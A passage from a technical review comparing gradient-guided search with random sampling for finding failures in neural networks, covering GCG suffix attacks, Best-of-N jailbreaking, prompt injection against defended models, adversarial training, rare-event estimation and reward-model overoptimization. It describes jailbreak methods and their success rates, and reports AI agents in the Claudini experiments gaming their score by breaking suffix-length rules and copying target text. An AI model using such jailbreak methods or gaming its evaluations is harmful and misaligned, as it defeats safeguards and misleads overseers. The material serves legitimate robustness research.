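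The one exception came when He and colleagues tested their own lightweight defence on Qwen-2.5-3B. A few hundred random draws of suffixes broke 38% of reviews, compared with 26% for GCG's short gradient search. They suspect that the random tokens exploited a bias towards the "positive" label that GCG had missed.

Training on random suffixes also gives weak protection against optimized ones. Howe and colleagues trained models of several sizes on RandomToken suffixes. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained little robustness. Training image classifiers on random signs had given similarly weak protection against gradient attacks.

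### What the gradient adds and what selection adds

Unlike RandomToken, GCG uses a gradient to choose which suffixes to test and starts each round from the best suffix of the previous round. A search can also keep improvements without a gradient, by changing tokens at random and undoing any change that raises the loss.

*Claudini* (2026) compared 33 published methods, including several that don't use gradients, and gave each the same amount of computation. The task was to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Since the targets are meaningless, a method can't rely on tricks specific to harmful requests. The table shows the average loss over five open models, where lower is better.

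| Method | Uses a gradient | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| Continuous search with projection (PGD) | Yes | 4.44 |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 9.24 |
| Evolutionary search (LLS) | No | 10.51 |
| PEZ | Yes | 11.21 |
| Random search keeping improvements (PRS) | No | 12.33 |
| Random changes keeping improvements (BoN) | No | 15.73 |

These losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, a model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would score about 12, so random search that kept improvements made the target about as likely as uniform random guessing would. Keeping improvements is not enough for this task, at least with this amount of computation.

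The gradient accounts for most of that difference. By the usual estimate, one gradient takes about as much computation as three runs of the model, and GCG's original settings use 512 runs per round to test suffixes. The gradient therefore adds less than 1% to the computation in each round, and it makes each test far more likely to include a useful swap.

But the gradient doesn't have to be accurate. Ciosek and colleagues also used their predicted gradients in GCG, while still measuring the true loss of each candidate. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded 50.9% of the time with predicted gradients and 49.4% with true gradients on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% and 17.2% of the time on Llama-2-7B. Both differences are well within the margin of error. Measuring the true loss in every round presumably stops gradient errors from accumulating, as they seem to do in multi-step attacks on embeddings.

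How a method uses the gradient also matters. AutoPrompt uses the same gradient as GCG but reached a loss twice as high. Of two continuous methods, PGD matched GCG, while PEZ did no better than some methods that use no gradient. A gradient helps only if the search can use it to choose actual tokens without losing most of the improvement.

The random-target task probably exaggerates how much the gradient matters in ordinary attacks. Making a model output ten unrelated tokens is much harder than flipping a yes-or-no classification, which random draws alone can often do. *Claudini* also removed parts that some methods normally rely on. PRS, for example, usually starts from a carefully written prompt and a suffix that has worked before, and BoN was designed to sample independent variations of a prompt.

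### Adversarial training and the cost of an attack

Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training quickly made their classifiers more resistant to GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples with GCG, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The training also made the models more resistant to BEAST, which builds its suffix one token at a time without using gradients.

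Robustness carried over less well when the attacker put the tokens somewhere else. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, but no model was reliably robust when they came at the beginning.

Attackers can compensate for a defence by searching longer. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with computation, roughly in the form

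ρ / (1 − ρ) = k × Cᵃ,

where ρ is the attack success rate, C is the computation used, and k and a are constants that depend on the model and task. There was no point at which a longer search suddenly stopped helping. For a model of fixed size, the attacker also had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time.

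Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the team's public data and found that the adversarial training computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training, which is a smaller share of its total training. These results are for text classifiers, and chatbots may behave differently. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest, but on spam some larger models were easier to attack than smaller ones.

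Token search also takes defenders a lot of computation, because they have to repeat it throughout training. In He and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, training on GCG suffixes took 22 times as much computation per step as training on small perturbations of the model's internal signals, which an attack can find with ordinary gradient steps. Training on perturbations also protected the model better, with GCG succeeding on 2% of film reviews, compared with 58% after training on GCG suffixes, though more rounds of GCG training might have lowered the second figure. The difference was smaller on the other two models, at 10% against 35% and 14% against 19%.

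An attacker's search time per success depends mainly on how often the search fails. In Ciosek and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, GCG took about 12 seconds per working suffix on Qwen2.5-3B, 50 seconds on Llama-2-7B and 100 seconds on Qwen3-4B.

### Several short runs or one long run

GCG refines a single suffix and never returns to the alternatives it rejected, so it can spend most of its time improving a poor starting choice. Xiao and colleagues split the usual 500 rounds into two stages. They made ten separate runs of 30 rounds, then continued the four most promising suffixes for another 50 rounds each.

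With suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B, this raised GCG's success rate on that model from 43.7% to 78.7%, and its average success rate on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%. It also raised the averages of two improved versions of GCG, from 52.7% to 69.3% and from 59.1% to 71.6%. Search time fell by more than half, although the number of rounds stayed the same.

Part of the gain came from a better rule for choosing among suffixes. The rule is based on a suffix's average loss, how many requests it already handles, and how badly it does on the hardest ones. Success on Llama-2-7B was 55.0% when the team used the rule only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice. With the total fixed at 500 rounds, several runs generally did better than one, but the benefit often peaked at around ten, probably because with more runs each one was too short to get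 far.

The ten initial runs are a form of random sampling, since each makes its random choices independently and the searcher keeps the best. But each sample is the result of 30 rounds of sequential search. Sampling whole runs independently is much more useful than sampling single tokens independently, because extra runs protect against a search getting stuck, while randomly drawn tokens would have to form a working suffix by luck.

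### Searching for better search methods

AI agents can now improve these algorithms. *Claudini* gave the agent Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of the 33 published methods, along with a program that scored new ones on the random-target task. The agent repeatedly wrote a method, tested it and studied the result, for about 100 experiments. Its best methods reached an average loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 4.43 for GCG. Optuna, a standard tuning program, adjusted the settings of 25 existing methods with 100 trials each. Its best result was 2.51.

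The new methods also worked on tasks they were not designed for. One succeeded on all 50 prompt-injection tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82% after tuning. In a separate experiment on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, agent-designed methods fooled the model on up to 80% of 40 new harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published method.

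Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. On one model, Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 during development when it started with the full collection, but only 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search, such as randomly replacing some tokens after a period without improvement.

The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, trying many random seeds and starting each search from the previous best suffix. The loss on the development task fell sharply, but results on new requests didn't improve. Within eight attempts, another agent, GPT-5.5, began starting the search with a copy of the target text, which was short enough to fit in the suffix. This gave the lowest loss of any method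 on that model, but when *Claudini* tested the method on prompt injection, it did worse than the tuned versions of existing methods.

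## Where random sampling does find failures

Random noise rarely makes a network misclassify a photograph, because only a tiny share of the directions in a high-dimensional space lead to a nearby error. Random sampling works much better when the attacker has only a few numbers to choose, or when failures make up a larger share of the possible inputs. In some of these cases it also works better than following the gradient.

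### Rotations and shifts of images

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker who can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. The attacker chooses three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. People still recognize the image easily, although many pixel values change by far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow.

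The team compared several ways of choosing the three numbers. The gradient attack took 200 steps from a random starting point, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shifts. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, 775 in total. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
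|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps were about as effective as a single random draw, and ten draws were far more effective. Restarting the gradient attack from ten random points would presumably have closed much of the gap, but only because each restart is also a random draw.

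Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few images and found many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, and with only three numbers to vary (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), it has few ways around a low one. On MNIST, the search also had no direction to follow in large flat regions. When Mądry's team searched over pixel perturbations instead, they reached peaks of about the same height from every starting point.

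Having so few numbers also makes a grid practical. Trying five values for each of three numbers takes 125 queries, while trying five values for each number in a CIFAR-10 photograph would take about 10²¹⁴⁷. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most damaging rotations and shifts. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations reduced accuracy only slightly further, so the coarser grid had already found most of the failures.

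The chance of failure varied widely between images. If every CIFAR-10 image the network got right had been equally vulnerable, ten draws would have left an accuracy of about 1.4% instead of the actual 20%. Most images failed at only a few points on the grid, while a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of the points or more.

Adding randomly rotated and shifted images to the training data raised accuracy under the grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Drawing ten transformations of each training image and training on the worst one raised accuracy to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection, with 6.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

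### Ten thousand variations of a request

Language models have far more than three numbers to vary, yet random sampling can work on them too. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and sent the target model up to 10,000 random variations of each, stopping when a reply was harmful. All the variations kept the request understandable. An automatic judge flagged harmful replies, which the researchers then checked by hand.

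The attack succeeded on 78% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, while asking once in plain words succeeded on one request in 159 (0.6%). With 100 draws instead of 10,000, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its success rate was 89% on GPT-4o and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so repetition alone could have produced some of these successes. To check this, the team also sent each plain request 500 times. On three leading models, 500 variations succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repetitions. The team also repeated the full attack with the sampling temperature at zero, which removes nearly all the randomness in the replies. Success on text requests fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the attack's success therefore came from varying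 the input.

When the researchers resent inputs that had worked once, they got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time overall. The rate was higher for text, at about 30%, and reached 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stopping at the first harmful reply favours inputs that worked by chance. Even so, 20% is probably well above the chance that a new variation works on a typical request, so the attack must have found some inputs that really were more likely to produce harmful replies.

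Hughes and colleagues found no clear relationship between which variations worked and what the request was about. They also prompted the models to compare successful and unsuccessful variations, and the models did not identify any difference. A sequential search over the same variations might therefore have gained little from using failed attempts to choose later ones.

### How unequal requests produce a power law

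The attack success rate rose with the number of draws, N, in a regular way:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 draws and 78% at 10,000, correspond to a of about 3.2 and b of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies the left-hand side by 0.53. For text requests, curves fitted to the first 1,000 draws predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

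This slow improvement appears only in the average over requests. If one draw succeeds on a request with probability p, then N independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential fall for individual requests. The average follows a power law because p differs so much from one request to another.

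After N draws, the attack has almost certainly succeeded on requests with p well above 1/N and almost certainly failed on those with p well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. Suppose that, close to zero, the density of requests at probability p is C × p^(b−1). The share below 1/N is then

∫ C p^(b−1) dp from 0 to 1/N = (C/b) × N^(−b).

The exact calculation changes the constant in front but not the power of N. Once most requests have succeeded, −log(success rate) is almost equal to the share that have not, which gives the fitted formula. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in N can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

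With b at 0.28, slightly more than half of the requests with p below a small threshold also have p below a tenth of that threshold. So in the long run, each tenfold increase in draws breaks a little under half of the remaining requests.

On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within its budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down.

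Taken literally, the formula implies that every request will eventually succeed, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may be true. But 10,000 draws are too few to distinguish a request with p = 10⁻⁷ from one that can never succeed.

Adding text from another attack can change how quickly success grows with the number of samples. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one such addition succeeded on 6.3% of requests by itself. Combined with random variations, it reduced the number of samples needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that success grew polynomially with the number of samples for plain requests but exponentially after an adversarial addition. This difference follows from the argument about unequal requests if the addition raises p even for the hardest requests.

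### Newer models

Random variations still worked on GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. With 1,000 variations per request, the success rate was 92.6% according to one automatic judge and 88.6% according to another (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*).

They also tried a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, which did better than random variations on the first attempt but worse by the fifteenth. Its success rate after 1,000 attempts was 75.2% by the first judge. The success rate on the first attempt is the average of p over all requests, while the rate after 1,000 attempts depends mainly on how many requests have p below about 0.001. The trained attacker seems to have had a higher average p but more requests on which it almost never succeeded.

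A test with few attempts can therefore rank attacks wrongly. Feng and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, to the values of p. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.0 points. It gave a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding.

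There is less evidence on 2026 models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on recent Claude models, none of which was random variation. The table shows the success rate per attempt for two of the families.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search that builds on earlier attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
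| Persuasion, one attempt without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |

Fixed templates did worst on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the two models they were tested on. An earlier version of the study described static obfuscation as almost fully neutralised. Simple random variations might do just as badly, but the study didn't test them.

These per-attempt rates are also a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. If every request had a 0.42% chance of being broken on each attempt, 1,000 independent attempts per request would break 98.5% of requests, but the total would be much lower if success were concentrated on a few requests.

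### Independent and sequential attempts with the same number of queries

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) directly compared independent and sequential attempts. The attacker in this comparison was an internal OpenAI model that received no training during the experiment, not GPT-Red itself, which OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacker had to write a message that made a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction.

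In the independent condition, the attacker made N separate attempts. In the sequential condition, it made N queries in a single session and could revise its earlier attacks after seeing the results. An attack counted as successful on a task if at least one attempt worked. Success rose with N in both conditions, but it was higher in the sequential condition, and the gap widened as N grew.

The experiment held fixed the attacker's weights, the tasks, the target model and the number of queries to it, but not the information the attacker had. After each query, the sequential attacker could receive the target's full response, the probabilities of the response's tokens and scores from judge models. It could also write programs to generate attacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from this feedback and how much came from remembering earlier attempts and trying something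 different.

A capable language model wrote each of the independent attempts in this experiment, so they were also much better than random noise. They succeeded often enough that drawing more of them helped, which probably made the gap smaller than it would have been against random text.

Other experiments suggest that some attacks meant to improve a prompt step by step succeed largely because they make many attempts. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) examined five such attacks, testing the prompt from each step separately and comparing it with the first. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent one other attack, consistently produced better prompts as the search went on. The others gained mostly from getting another try at each step.

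This can't explain why the sequential attempts did better in GPT-Red's comparison, because both conditions had the same number of attempts. But it does make comparisons that don't control for the number of attempts hard to interpret.

Sampling many replies to a prompt also takes little computation. One GCG step needs about 92 times as much as generating one 256-token reply. Beyer and colleagues raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points by moving computation from search to sampling, without increasing the total. The table shows how GCG's success depended on the number of search steps and the number of replies sampled from the final prompt.

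| Model | 5 steps, 1 reply | 5 steps, 50 replies | 250 steps, 1 reply | 250 steps, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra refusal training | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit-breaker defence | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |

On the first two models, sampling 50 replies after a very short search produced harmful replies to more requests than a long search with one reply. On Llama 2 with extra refusal training, neither method worked well alone, but sampling 50 replies after a long search produced harmful replies to half of the requests. The long search had raised the chance of a harmful reply from almost zero to a level where 50 samples could often include one.

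### The probability of failure per draw

Whether random sampling works depends on the probability that one draw causes a failure:

p = P(the model fails on x), with x drawn from the sampling distribution.

A single random rotation and shift made the network misclassify about a third of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fitted curve reaches a success rate of 50% after about 250 variations, so p, the chance that a single random try succeeds, is a few in a thousand for a typical request. For random noise on a photograph, p can be many orders of magnitude smaller.

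The number of dimensions affects random sampling only by changing p, the probability that a single draw causes a failure. Random draws can therefore find failures even in a very large space, as they did with Square Attack's stripes and the random suffixes for film reviews.

A small p rules out random sampling but doesn't guarantee that a sequential search will work. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. The chance that a random input produces one particular output is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Nobody knows a practical way to search for an input that does, because a wrong guess gives no useful hint about what to try next.

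### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If n independent draws produce no failures, the failure probability p is probably below 3/n. Showing this way that p is below 10⁻⁹ would take three billion draws. Even a probability of 10⁻⁹ can matter, since a model that handles a billion inputs a day would fail about once a day.

ARC compared methods for estimating these probabilities from far fewer draws. The researchers tested the methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random input text. For each distribution, they chose 256 tokens and asked how often a random input would make each one the model's top prediction for the next token. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

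Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which the rare event is more common, and then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the original probability of an input x and Q(x) is its new one, then

p = the average over draws from Q of [P(x)/Q(x) if x causes the event, and 0 otherwise].

For example, suppose one draw in ten from Q causes the event, and each of those inputs is a million times as likely under Q as under the original distribution. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷, and a few hundred draws are enough to get it.

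A suitable Q is hard to find. One of ARC's two methods used gradients to make helpful tokens more likely at each position, treating the positions as independent. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, with steps adapted from GCG. Both methods have to find inputs that cause the event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which reports these experiments, points out that this is at least as hard as finding adversarial inputs to train on.

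Extrapolation estimates how often a model fails without having to find an input that makes it fail. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce a failure. ARC's main version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. With 65,000 samples, this gives about four billion artificial ones. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

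In ARC's tests, both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation. Extrapolating with a bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. ARC remains interested in extrapolation because it might work when searching for examples is hopeless, as with SHA-256. The tests covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent, while the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or many actions.

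ARC's ranking also relied on a correction that would not be available in practice. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which ARC's scoring rule treats as an infinite error, so ARC used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a score that allows zeros and needs no such adjustment. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while ARC's main extrapolation method overestimated their probabilities.

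Parulekar and Liu added a third approach, multilevel splitting, which turns one rare event into a series of common ones.

1. Draw a population of samples, and score each by how close it comes to causing the event.
2. Set a threshold that some share of the population passes, and replace the samples that fail it with copies of those that pass.
3. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a sample back below the threshold.
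4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the samples cause the event, then multiply together the shares that passed at each level.

If a tenth of the samples pass at each level, nine levels are enough to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. This method is a sequential search that also estimates how unlikely its results are. Parulekar and Liu ran it on internal activations instead of text. They used an approximate distribution of those activations, so errors in that distribution carry over into the estimates.

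Splitting gave less biased estimates than ARC's extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. ARC's method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it mostly overestimated, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. The probabilities treated as true are also uncertain, because they were estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs, and an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that many.

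## Experiments on search against learned evaluators

Reward models, value networks and language-model judges are all neural networks that score inputs, such as answers to questions, positions in a game or designs of molecules. A system that looks for highly rated inputs searches the evaluator's input space, much as an attacker searches a classifier's, and can find inputs that the evaluator overrates.

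The search usually has no original input to stay close to and no perturbation budget. Many of the highly rated inputs are good, so a high score alone doesn't show that the evaluator has failed, and experiments need a second, more trustworthy measure of quality to compare it with. Random sampling also has a much better starting point than noise, because best-of-N usually draws its candidates from a trained language model and nearly all of them are sensible text.

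### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning against a reward model

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one people will prefer, then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a search raises the reward model's score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

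They then searched for answers that each proxy rated highly. For best-of-N, they sampled up to 60,000 answers to a prompt. For reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjusted a language model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Both methods use the proxy's scores but not its input gradient. Best-of-N is the random-sampling baseline, while reinforcement learning is a sequential search because each batch of answers comes from a model adjusted using earlier scores.

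The team measured how far each method had moved from the original model's answers with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and can vary with the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from runs with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimization before the gold score fell.

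For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. Doubling the distance reached with 1,000 samples would take about fifty billion samples. In reinforcement learning, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly linearly.

Reinforcement learning, which searches sequentially, moved much further from the original model than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so comparing the two at the same d isn't fair. Gao and colleagues therefore also compared them at equal proxy scores, where the two looked similarly harmful. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it went on to reach a higher peak gold score.

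A linear model suggests why. Suppose the true score of an input x is w·x and the proxy's score is (w + e)·x, where e is the proxy's error. A step along the proxy's gradient that raises the proxy score by s raises the true score by

s × w·(w + e) / ‖w + e‖².

If a searcher instead draws random directions and keeps one that raises the proxy score by s, the average true gain is the same, because the part of a random direction that doesn't change the proxy score has no average effect on the true score. If e is perpendicular to w and three times as long, the true gain averages only a tenth of s under either method. The methods differ in how large s can get. For an input the size of an ImageNet photograph, a step along the best of a million random directions raises both scores only an eightieth as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

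In this model the true score never falls, and random errors in the scores wouldn't make it fall either. Gao and colleagues prove that if the gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent Gaussian noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores always raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises. They attribute the decline seen in the experiment mainly to the search reaching answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. The experiment may understate the problem with human preferences, since the gold evaluator is the same type of network as the proxies and could share some of their errors.

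The number of samples needed to match the gains from reinforcement learning depends heavily on the task. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the best score among N samples at every N tested, but by less as N grew. Extending the curves suggests that an early version of the model would need between a million and 100 million samples to match later versions. The paper cites a figure of 100 to 1,000 samples for mathematics.

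### High scores for gibberish

The proxies in the 2022 experiment were small, but a search can find much larger errors in current reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two open models with 8 billion parameters, one of which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. An attacking language model writes a response, a fixed rule replaces the response's tokens with others, and the reward model scores the resulting gibberish. The attacking model is then trained on the score by reinforcement learning. The attack needs no gradients from the reward model.

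The team tried two replacement rules. One shuffled the vocabulary at random, and the other decoded one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary. They tested each rule on 100 prompts with eight responses per prompt, and compared each response's score with the score of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Llama-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5 |
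|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |
| Attack, mismatched vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |

Against the Llama-based model, text from the shuffled vocabulary scored an average of −18.2 before any training, even worse than random tokens. The high scores must therefore come from the search.

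The random baseline had only eight draws per prompt, while the attack scored 512 responses in every training step. But more draws would hardly have helped. On the Llama-based model, the best of eight random sequences scored only about 1.1 points above their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5's average is more than 25 standard deviations above the random sequences' average.

The score also rose sharply near the end of the text. With mismatched vocabularies, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, and the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. A search that judged responses by their early parts would have discarded these responses.

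This attack didn't penalize moving away from ordinary language. Developers often add such a penalty when they train on a reward model, and it makes gibberish less likely. In the 2022 experiments, however, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

### Guided search through a solution

Language models solve mathematical problems in steps, and developers train verifiers to score partial solutions. Some verifiers estimate whether each step is correct, and others the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. With best-of-N, the verifier scores only finished solutions. Beam search uses it along the way:

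1. Draw several candidates for the first step.
2. Score them and keep the best few.
3. Draw several continuations of each one kept, and repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete.

The search receives scores but no gradients, and independent sampling is the natural baseline. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-N, which samples solutions independently and uses the scores to choose among them. The experiments used 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, a version of Google's PaLM 2, and up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-N with large ones. A more thorough search, which looked several steps ahead before scoring each candidate, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

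Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse with larger budgets, while best-of-N did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N on the next two levels, and no method helped much on the hardest. Some of beam search's solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. The team took both as signs that the search was exploiting errors in the verifier.

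Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a larger reversal with two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On MATH, search guided by estimates of the final outcome had higher coverage with one solution per problem. Repeated sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32, even though the search generated eight candidates at each step for every path it kept.

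The main cause was that the verifier discarded good partial solutions. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, partial solutions that could have led to the right answer were available at some step, but the search kept none of them. Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, made the search more likely to keep a good one.

The two studies disagree about how problem difficulty affects search. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, search fell furthest behind on the harder problems. With outcome estimates and 32 solutions, the deficit was 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Coverage counts a rare correct solution whenever it is sampled, even if no verifier would have picked it. Best-of-N also needs the verifier to pick the correct solution, so a poor verifier hurts best-of-N as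 well as search.

### Later tests of guided search

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a newer 7-billion-parameter model with its matching verifier on 23 sets of math problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, against 71.9% for the better of two versions of beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search, which rates a step by the scores of finished solutions that follow from it. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. The verifier's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search relies on those early scores, which best-of-N can ignore.

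In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers on MATH training problems and tested them outside mathematics. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Method | MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
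| 25 samples, vote weighted by verifier | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search on predicted outcome | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Random acceptance of steps by score, then vote | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 |

On the three subjects outside mathematics, beam search guided by step-correctness scores did worse than a single sample without search, although it generated more than thirty times as much text on average. In a smaller test with varying budgets, beam search remained competitive on MATH but lost accuracy on Olympiad mathematics and science as the budget grew. Scoring the predicted outcome worked much better, probably because a step can be correct without bringing the solution closer.

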